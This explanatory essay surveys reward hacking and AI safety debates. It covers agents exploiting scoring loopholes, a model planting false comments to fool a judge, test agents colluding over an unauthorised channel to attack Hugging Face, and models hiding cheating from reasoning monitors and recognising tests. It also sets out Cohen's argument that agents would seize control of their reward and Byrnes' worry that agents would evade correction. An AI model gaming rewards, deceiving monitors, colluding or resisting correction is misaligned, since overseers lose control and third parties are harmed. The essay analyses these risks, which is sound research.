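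The loophole also has to bring more reward than the intended behavior. Dharna and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent that learned to play Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and making tools, first by copying videos of people and then from rewards for making items. By closing a menu at the right moment, it could make an item appear without crafting it. The item was useless, but it counted toward the reward. An agent that had copied all kinds of human play got stuck on this trick and never learned to make a pickaxe. Another agent, which had copied only the first few minutes of games, when people make basic tools, avoided the trick. It knew how to make real tools, which led to much more reward later on. Greater skill can therefore steer an agent away from a loophole if the intended behavior brings more reward in the long run.

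### Loopholes in researchers' own systems

FunSearch, the DeepMind system that preceded AlphaEvolve, found both discoveries and loopholes through the same search. In its best-known result, it made the biggest improvement in 20 years on the problem of finding the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that it also found where the computer stored the correct answer to a problem and changed that answer to make it easier to match.

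In the dungeon game NetHack, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a character called the Oracle, who lives between the fourth and ninth levels. Earlier methods had often failed, but this agent was scored as succeeding 40% of the time. When the researchers watched it play, they saw that it never left the first level. It hunted for a yellow mold and ate it, which made its character hallucinate. Every monster then changed its appearance at random, and when one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the scoring program recorded a success. Previous agents had not found this loophole. The researchers suspect theirs did because it explored more effectively, helped by extra rewards based on a language model's judgment of what counts as progress.

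The next case is harder to classify because the agent did what its designers asked. DeepMind trained a neural network to control a tokamak, a reactor that holds extremely hot gas in place with magnetic coils. The network kept the gas stable for two seconds. Martin Riedmiller, a leader of the project, said the physicists had thought this impossible. But the network used coils meant for another purpose, in a way that put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new but asked the team never to use it again because they feared it would break the reactor. Because the reward measured the gas and not the strain, the agent found a strategy that was both new and seriously hazardous.

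A language model can exploit another model that judges its work. A system called ACES had one model write programming puzzles and a second label the skills each puzzle required, with the aim of collecting puzzles for every combination of skills. In an experiment that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that falsely listed extra skills as required. The second model copied those skills into its labels, so the collection appeared far more varied than it was. The researchers stopped this by removing the comments before the second model saw the code. The first model may not have intended to deceive anyone, since the system kept puzzles that seemed to fill a gap, and false comments made puzzles look as if they did.

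### What can 26 stories show?

These cases come from a collection of 26 accounts, of which 16 are new and 10 come from the public record. Dharna and colleagues asked on social media and through their professional networks for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and approached some researchers directly. They mostly left out experiments that researchers had staged to see whether a model would deceive or threaten someone.

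A collection like this can show that loopholes occur in many kinds of system, including robots, games, image generators and language models, and that experts fail to foresee them. It can't show how often they occur, because people whose agents behaved as expected had nothing to submit. Dharna and colleagues may be right that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI, but 26 selected surprises can't establish that. The collection could also understate the problem, because people can't report loopholes they didn't notice. In the NetHack case, the researchers might have published a 40% success rate if they had not watched the agent play.

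### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that its own agents, which were being tested on their hacking ability, were probably responsible. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack.

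METR thinks the agents were trying more to understand how the test's scoring program worked than to steal the answers. An agent could use that knowledge to work out what the task required or to get points without doing the task. Either way, the agents treated a real company's systems as a source of information about their score, and the score did not account for the damage to that company.

This is better evidence about current agents than most of the 26 stories, because it involved recent models and an outside organisation investigated it. But it is a single incident, and METR inferred the motive from what the agents wrote and did.

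### Would an advanced agent take control of its own reward?

More careful designers could have prevented most of these loopholes. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* argues that one loophole would remain even if designers could measure exactly what people want (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022).

Michael Cohen, who also worked on the mentor-guided agents described earlier, explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Imagine a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The agent has to work out what produces the reward, and two explanations fit everything it has seen:

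- The reward is the number on the box.
- The reward is the number the camera sees.

The agent can test these explanations by holding a piece of paper with the number 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.4, the reward will still be 1, which rules out the first explanation. From then on, the agent can get the most reward by controlling the camera's input. To keep doing so for as long as possible, it would have to stop people from interfering. Cohen concludes that it would take over the world if it could, and use all the available energy to protect its reward, leaving none for growing food.

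Something similar happened on a very small scale in an experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount. People watched a simulated robot hand and judged how well it was grasping objects. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen sets out in the interview. The right-hand column gives a case where each assumption might fail. All but the last of these cases draw on his remarks.

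| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| 1. It forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as people do | An agent with a narrow task that never has to work out its goal |
| 2. It plans rationally and knows when information is worth having | An agent that its designers deliberately built to plan differently |
| 3. It does not start out almost certain that reward comes from what people care about | A chess program, for which "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a theory about computers and people |
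| 4. It can test its explanations cheaply | An agent that cares only about the next few rewards |
| 5. A way to take over exists, and the agent is likely to find it | An agent sealed in a room with one person, if it cares only about reward before that person leaves |
| 6. It beats weaker opponents whenever winning is possible | A strong agent with a hidden weakness, such as KataGo |

Assumption 5 depends most on finding new strategies, since no one has ever taken over the world. Assumption 1 is about finding explanations, and assumption 6 is about carrying out a strategy when people resist. An agent could therefore work out that it would benefit from controlling its reward but have no way to do it.

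Assumption 4 depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the agent normally earns 0.6 points per step and would lose 6 points by running a test. It assigns a 1% probability to the camera determining its reward, in which case it could earn 1 point per step by controlling the camera's view. The expected gain from the test is 0.01 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.004 points for each remaining step, so the test is worthwhile if the agent has more than 1,500 steps left, ignoring the risk that people will notice and switch it off.

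To remove the incentive to tamper with rewards, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose a principle called current-RF optimization in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. An agent built this way judges every plan by its current reward function, even if the plan would change that function. It therefore gains nothing by rewriting the function to give the maximum score. This principle would not be enough in Cohen's example, because holding paper in front of a camera changes the input to the reward function without changing the function itself.

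### Do trained agents want reward?

Critics object that an agent may not care about reward at all. The interview mentions a well-known version of this objection, Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target*. One host compares training to breeding dogs. If a breeder picks the dog that does a trick best from each litter, later dogs will do it well without knowing that anyone is selecting them. Reward might likewise shape an agent without becoming its goal.

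Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. It can't know in advance what each game rewards, so it has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do. It could then tamper with that observation. He also thinks it implausible that an agent could be far better than people at getting reward in many different settings without trying to get it.

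In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen accepts that an agent will probably consider that its goal might be something in the world, such as winning at chess. He says his critics are wrong to conclude that it will consider nothing else. The dispute is therefore largely about assumption 3. If training made an agent almost certain that its goal was to clean the room, it would have no reason to test whether the camera mattered more.

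The video game example supports Cohen only in part. A person learning a new game also uses the score to find out what to do, but rarely wants to fake a higher score. People can treat a score as evidence of the goal without making it their goal. Cohen's reply is more convincing for agents that keep receiving reward while they work than for those that get none after training. He expects agents that get no reward after training to be less useful for some tasks, because they can't find out when they have misunderstood their goal.

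The hosts also raise evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who often use contraception. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and can only test changes in real lives. Sperm banks are too recent for people to have evolved to use them, but a training program can test an agent in imagined situations before they occur. This is a good reason to expect training to fit agents to reward more closely than evolution fitted people to reproduction, though not necessarily perfectly.

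### Does catastrophe follow?

One of the hosts suggests that an agent that wants reward might settle for changing a number in its own memory, which seems much easier than taking over the world. Cohen replies that people would notice and switch it off, so it would also need to stop them. If it cared about rewards over a million years, even a tiny reduction in the risk of interruption would be worth pursuing.

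That reply works only for an agent that looks very far ahead. If each reward counts for 0.99 times as much as the one before it, all the rewards after step 1,000 make up only about 0.004% of the total the agent could expect. At one step per second, the agent would have almost no reason to care about anything more than 17 minutes away. Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent shouldn't behave as his argument predicts, but he warns that an agent told to maximise reward for an hour might try to break the clock that ends the hour.

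The hosts also ask whether several advanced agents might keep one another in check. Cohen thinks a more advanced agent could offer the others maximum reward forever in return for not interfering, and that they would have no reason to refuse. The Hugging Face attack makes unauthorised cooperation between agents more plausible. But about 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join, so the attack doesn't show that every agent would accept such an offer.

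Taking over the world might also be too difficult. Cohen doesn't expect human-level AI to manage it, and he doubts that moderately advanced agents would try, because people would switch them off. His argument is about agents advanced enough to succeed. KataGo's losses to amateurs who know the ring trap give some reason to doubt that even highly advanced agents would.

Cohen does not claim that catastrophe is certain. His essay, which he wrote for a prize competition, assumes that human-level AI arrives by 2070 and lists the ways people might survive what follows:

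| Route to survival | Cohen's estimate |
|---|---|
| Governments ban dangerous agents and enforce the ban | 20% |
| A smaller group stops everyone else from using them | 28% |
| Almost nobody careless ever runs such an agent | 3% |
| Every agent that careless developers run breaks at least one of the six assumptions | 10% |

These add up to 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of catastrophe. Cohen says he chose optimistic figures and added them as if the routes never overlapped. The figures are still personal judgments about events with no precedent. Someone who thought training usually makes agents short-sighted, or almost certain of their intended goal, could accept every step of the argument and still arrive at a much lower risk.

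### Does penalising a hack remove it?

Designers who find a loophole can close it or penalise agents for using it, but closing it may lead the agent to another. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that earned reward in the game StarCraft II for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. The agents let the shields recover so they could damage them again. After the researchers fixed this, agents learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units. The game's own AI then took over and fought well for them.

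A penalty applies only when someone detects the hack. Suppose a model solves coding tasks honestly 40% of the time, cheats in an obvious way 50% of the time, and cheats in a way its monitor misses 10% of the time. If a penalty eliminates the obvious cheating and the other two stay in the same ratio, the model will be honest 80% of the time and cheat secretly 20% of the time. Total cheating has fallen from 60% to 20%, but the monitor misses all of what remains. If secret cheating earns 100 points and honest work earns 60, further training will make secret cheating more common.

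In 2001, Claus Wilke and colleagues saw this happen with simple computer programs that copied themselves and mutated. The researchers wanted to prevent mutations that sped up copying, so they tested each mutant in isolation and discarded any that copied faster. The copying rate rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to detect the test and stop copying until it was over. The programs had no understanding or intention, so a program doesn't need either to hide its behaviour from a test.

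Language models can do something similar. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had one model read another's written reasoning and look for plans to cheat on coding tasks. When they penalised such plans, limited training made the second model behave better. With too much training, it still cheated at a significant rate but no longer revealed its intention in its reasoning.

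Newer models may behave better, but a perfect test result isn't enough to show it. GPT-6 Astra's perfect result in OpenAI's test of overstepping may mean that training removed the behaviour, but a model that recognised the test could get the same result. Models have been able to spot some tests since at least 2024, when Claude 3 Opus found a sentence about pizza toppings among unrelated documents and wrote that someone might have put it there to test its attention. A more convincing check would use a kind of test that wasn't used in training and looks like ordinary work.

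Avoiding a penalty is therefore a different skill from avoiding harm. An agent avoids a penalty by predicting what its monitor will record, but to avoid harm it has to predict what will happen to people and things, and act on that prediction even when doing so doesn't affect its reward. Penalties teach an agent to avoid harm only where the monitor's record matches the harm.

The tokamak agent could not have learned from its reward to protect the reactor, because the reward did not penalize mechanical strain. The engineers solved the problem by removing the auxiliary coils from its control and retraining it. The new agent kept the gas stable without straining the machine, but like the old one, it had not learned to avoid mechanical strain.

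## What does each answer imply for safety?

The safeguards an agent needs depend on whether it finds new strategies or only repeats familiar ones, and on whether it makes costly errors. An error here, as in the definition of an efficient agent, is something that sets back the agent's own goal, so an agent that never errs can still do enormous harm.

### Four kinds of agent

| New strategies? | Costly errors? | Main danger | Main protection |
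|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Familiar accidents, wherever people use the agent | Narrow permissions, backups, approval for permanent changes |
| No | No | People who misuse it or give it a bad goal | Control over who uses it, and existing laws |
| Yes | Yes | Lasting harm that nobody saw coming | Isolation, small trials, monitoring that can stop it quickly |
| Yes | No | A wrong goal, pursued in ways people can't foresee or stop | The right goal from the start, or not building the agent |

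The PocketOS accident was a familiar kind of mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology fits this situation best. They expect AI to do little better than trained people at tasks like forecasting elections, and they treat accidents as a problem for ordinary engineering. Few people would call today's agents reliable but unoriginal, though an airline wants an agent like that to issue refunds.

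The attack on Hugging Face looks more like the work of agents that improvise and make mistakes. Their designers had not expected them to cooperate, but people noticed the attack and investigated it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to think the industry is in roughly this position. According to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*, he wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

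If an agent has the wrong goal, its errors protect people because they reveal that the goal is wrong. Making such an agent more reliable would therefore make it more dangerous. Several of the researchers below expect future agents to be both inventive and reliable, but none claims that such agents exist now.

### Predicting a better player

If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue will get some predictions wrong. Arbital calls this Vingean unpredictability, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. It is the classic reason for cognitive uncontainability, Arbital's term for people's inability to foresee all the strategies an agent might use.

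The air conditioner described earlier illustrates a stronger form. People in the eleventh century would not have believed it would work even if they had an exact blueprint, because they did not know how pressure affects temperature or how electricity can drive a compressor. A person who reviews an agent's plans in advance could be in the same position.

People can still predict what an agent will achieve without knowing how. A beginner who can't guess a chess engine's next move can safely predict that it will win. This requires knowing what the agent is trying to achieve and whether it is capable enough to overcome any opponent or obstacle. For the cleaning robot, people can safely predict that the floor will look clean to the camera. KataGo's losses show that such predictions can fail when the agent has a hidden weakness.

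Another limit of Vinge's argument is that it rules out only perfect prediction. Suppose a chess fan predicts each of an engine's moves with 95% accuracy. Over 40 moves, they will get two wrong on average, and they have only a 13% chance of getting them all right. Playing their own predictions could lose them the game, even though they predicted nearly all of the engine's moves. Safety depends on whether the 5% they missed includes the dangerous moves.

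An agent can also outperform people and still be predictable. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments did better mostly because it was faster, and a canvasser who predicted every word it wrote still couldn't have typed that fast. Unpredictability doesn't show skill either, since a player who moves at random is also unpredictable.

People can sometimes rule out whole classes of strategy. We understand chemistry well enough to expect that no agent, however clever, could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions. It is harder to be sure what a computer can affect. Arbital describes a hypothetical program that is supposed to play noughts and crosses but uses its transistors as a radio to reach the internet. An access limit gives good protection against an unpredictable agent only if the people who design the limit know all the ways the agent can act.

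### Can people correct an agent while it learns?

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn mostly from experience. They concede that people will have fewer chances to intervene when agents work alone on long-term goals, and that agents may be harder to interpret if they stop reasoning like people. But they also expect safety benefits, because a learning agent can adjust when its hardware breaks or a pandemic changes how people live, and can change its behaviour when it sees that it is upsetting someone.

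They also think people can correct a bad reward by trial and error. For a fitness assistant, a simple version might be

reward = a × steps + b × hours of sleep − c × resting heart rate

The agent learns to increase this reward, while a second process adjusts a, b and c to make the user more satisfied. If the agent nags the user into walking at two in the morning, the user's satisfaction falls and the second process reduces a. Silver and Sutton argue that feedback like this could stop an agent that makes paperclips before it uses up the Earth's resources, though they don't promise perfect alignment. Their case depends most on the claim that people will notice an agent's errors, or its designers' errors in choosing the reward, in time to correct them.

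Steven Byrnes, in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), agrees that powerful agents will learn from experience but thinks the usual way of correcting them will eventually fail. Developers now train an agent, see what it does, and if they don't like it, switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes expects this to work for quite a while and to make companies a lot of money, but to stop working once an agent can plan around correction as it would any other obstacle. Just as a person who suspects that the cafeteria will be closed packs a lunch, an agent that expects its developers to change its goal may hide the goal or copy itself to another computer.

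Byrnes doesn't think the adjustable reward helps. The assistant could raise the user's step count by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker, or raise reported satisfaction by threatening the user. If every mix of signals rewards something dangerous, a better way of choosing the mix can't make the agent safe.

Byrnes also points out that agents of this type usually judge a plan by a learned estimate of its value, and the actual reward corrects that estimate only after they have carried out the plan. If the plan is to escape or rewrite the reward, the correction comes too late. This is another mistake that can happen only once, but here the developers are the ones who don't get a second chance. In the comments on his essay, Byrnes accepts that an agent that keeps learning will soon become familiar with most new situations, but makes an exception for irreversible actions.

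One commenter suggests that companies may have to solve reward hacking to make agents extremely capable, and that the solutions would also help make them safe. The Minecraft agent that got stuck on a worthless trick is some evidence for this. Another commenter expects the fixes to work in every case that developers test but fail in more extreme ones.

Byrnes's criticism applies to agents that learn nearly everything from reward. He thinks today's language models get most of their behaviour from human writing, and that when one seems nice, this is some evidence that it is. Trial and error still catches problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* describes how OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests showed that it deceived users more than its predecessor and exceeded its permissions. But Byrnes expects developers to train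 such warning signs away and believe they have solved the problem.

The last safety benefit Silver and Sutton list is that physical experience takes time. An AI system can't finish a drug trial overnight, so the need for real experiments may slow its self-improvement. This seems right for medicine but not for mathematics or programming, where agents can practise on a computer. The delay also applies only to learning, so an agent that has already learned how to delete a database can still do it in seconds.

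Byrnes contrasts Silver and Sutton's enthusiasm with other DeepMind researchers' work on MONA, a method meant to avoid effective strategies that people don't understand. An agent that plans only a short way ahead has less reason to resist correction, but it can't make the long plans that Silver and Sutton want. Byrnes finds MONA too limiting and thinks advanced agents will probably need long-term goals, though he wishes they didn't.

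### Should anyone build long-term planners?

*Regulating advanced artificial agents*, an article in Science by Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), calls for regulating AI systems that nobody can safely test. Its lead author, Michael Cohen, argues elsewhere that advanced agents would take control of their reward. The article extends this concern to any agent that plans over a long period, because deceiving people and escaping their control can help with many goals. It proposes that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

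They want a ban instead of a safety test because they think testing is unlikely to reveal the danger. A test that gives an agent a real chance to take control is itself dangerous, and an agent may recognise when the chance is fake. The proposal therefore depends on the claim that a capable agent would rarely give itself away by mistake.

Suppose an agent tries to escape whenever it mistakes a test for a real opportunity, and it faces 1,000 independent tests. If it is fooled once in 1,000 tests on average, it has a 37% chance of passing them all. To have a 95% chance, it must be fooled no more than about once in 20,000 tests. Testing would therefore catch many agents that make occasional errors. But an agent might wait for an opportunity that no one could stage, such as control of a real power grid. Even a fairly careless agent could then pass.

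The ban also has practical problems. Regulators would have to decide when an agent becomes "sufficiently capable", and companies want agents that can handle longer tasks. Byrnes also fears such agents but thinks they may need so little computing power that trying to stop them from spreading would be "rather hopeless". If he is wrong, controlling the resources could at least buy time.

### Would ordinary safeguards be enough?

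Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that limit damage whatever its cause, such as monitoring, restricted access and automatic shutdown at a set threshold. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies, because this would concentrate power and make any single failure more serious. They also expect companies to trust an AI system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones.

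This position depends most on errors showing up where they do little harm. That is plausible for an agent that misreads refund requests, since an airline will see many mistakes before it lets the agent handle larger sums. It is less plausible for a rare disaster, or for an agent that behaves differently when more is at stake. The position also assumes that AI can't become much better than people at tasks such as persuasion, and the experiments with canvassers and debaters are some evidence against that.

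A critic could also say that ordinary safeguards block only the routes their designers thought of. Designers did miss the stray token at PocketOS and the unauthorised channel in the Hugging Face attack, but people could have understood both routes in advance, and a security specialist might have found them. These incidents therefore support improving ordinary safeguards more than abandoning them. The case for abandoning them would be stronger if an agent used a strategy as foreign to us as the air conditioner was to the eleventh century, but no known incident clearly involves one.

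### Keeping people in the research

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that developers should train AI specifically to work with human researchers on choosing problems, designing experiments and analysing failures, rather than leave AI research to AI systems. They quote Silver and Sutton's admission that autonomous agents give people fewer chances to intervene, and want people to take part at every step so they can steer the work. They expect collaboration to be faster as well as safer, because people and machines are currently good at different things.

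Weston and Foerster's argument depends most on people continuing to understand AI's discoveries well enough to contribute. Grandmasters have learned some of AlphaZero's ideas, which gives this claim limited support. But human-machine chess teams eventually became no better than a machine alone, and Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas.

Faster agents could make the arrangement harder to sustain even if people still have something to add. Suppose agents need an hour to run an experiment and people need eight hours to discuss it. If the agents become ten times faster, each round shortens only from 9 hours to 8.1. A competitor that skips the discussion could run 81 six-minute rounds in the same time. The discussion would have to prevent a great many wasted experiments to make up for that.

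According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI similarly opposes AI that improves itself without human involvement unless this can be done safely. The company also warns that people could lose practical control as AI does more of the research. If skipping human review is faster, a company that keeps it will need some assurance that its competitors will too.

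### A safety case before training

Regulators can require whoever carries out a dangerous activity to show that it is safe enough, instead of banning it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

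On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any reinforcement learning run for the most advanced models. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, but the company calls that an "aspirational north star". It says matching aviation's rigour will be hard because new abilities bring new and complex behaviour.

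The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main guidelines. Developers should avoid rewarding hacks, attack their own test environments to find gaps, keep records that agents can't alter, and track whether models recognise when they are being tested. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, since that could teach the model to hide its intentions. A live monitor should alert someone on call and be able to pause the run before it does harm.

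According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The people in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

These would be substantial improvements. Mowshowitz doubts they would be enough, but thinks fully implementing them would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice. They cover only reinforcement learning, not how companies use the finished model. The managers with a veto also work for the company that wants the run to succeed.

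The proposal depends most on developers being able to identify the serious ways an agent could go wrong and detect them in time. An aircraft's safety case can draw on decades of known failures, but a new strategy has no such record. An agent's safety case will therefore be more convincing if it shows that the agent can't reach anything important than if it lists bad actions and explains why each is unlikely. Monitoring also has to be fast. If the person on call had five minutes to respond, an agent could repeat the nine-second deletion at PocketOS more than 30 times before the run paused.

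### A limit on how far AI can surpass people

Two months later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further and proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company's reason, quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, is that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold.

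The proposal to limit how clever an agent's plans can be rests on cognitive uncontainability, the idea that people can't foresee every strategy a smarter agent might find. If people could always judge the plans by their results, they would have less reason to limit how clever they are. Patients do rely on surgeons whose decisions they don't understand, but other surgeons can check those decisions, whereas perhaps only another AI could check a superintelligence's.

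It is also unclear how to measure the limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI favours perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower one. Pachocki acknowledges that different labs' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's own figures, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

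Perplexity may also fail to measure a model's ability to find new strategies. The Go network that DeepMind trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but lost to it. A language model could likewise stay below a limit based on text prediction and then use reward or search to learn strategies that no person has written down.
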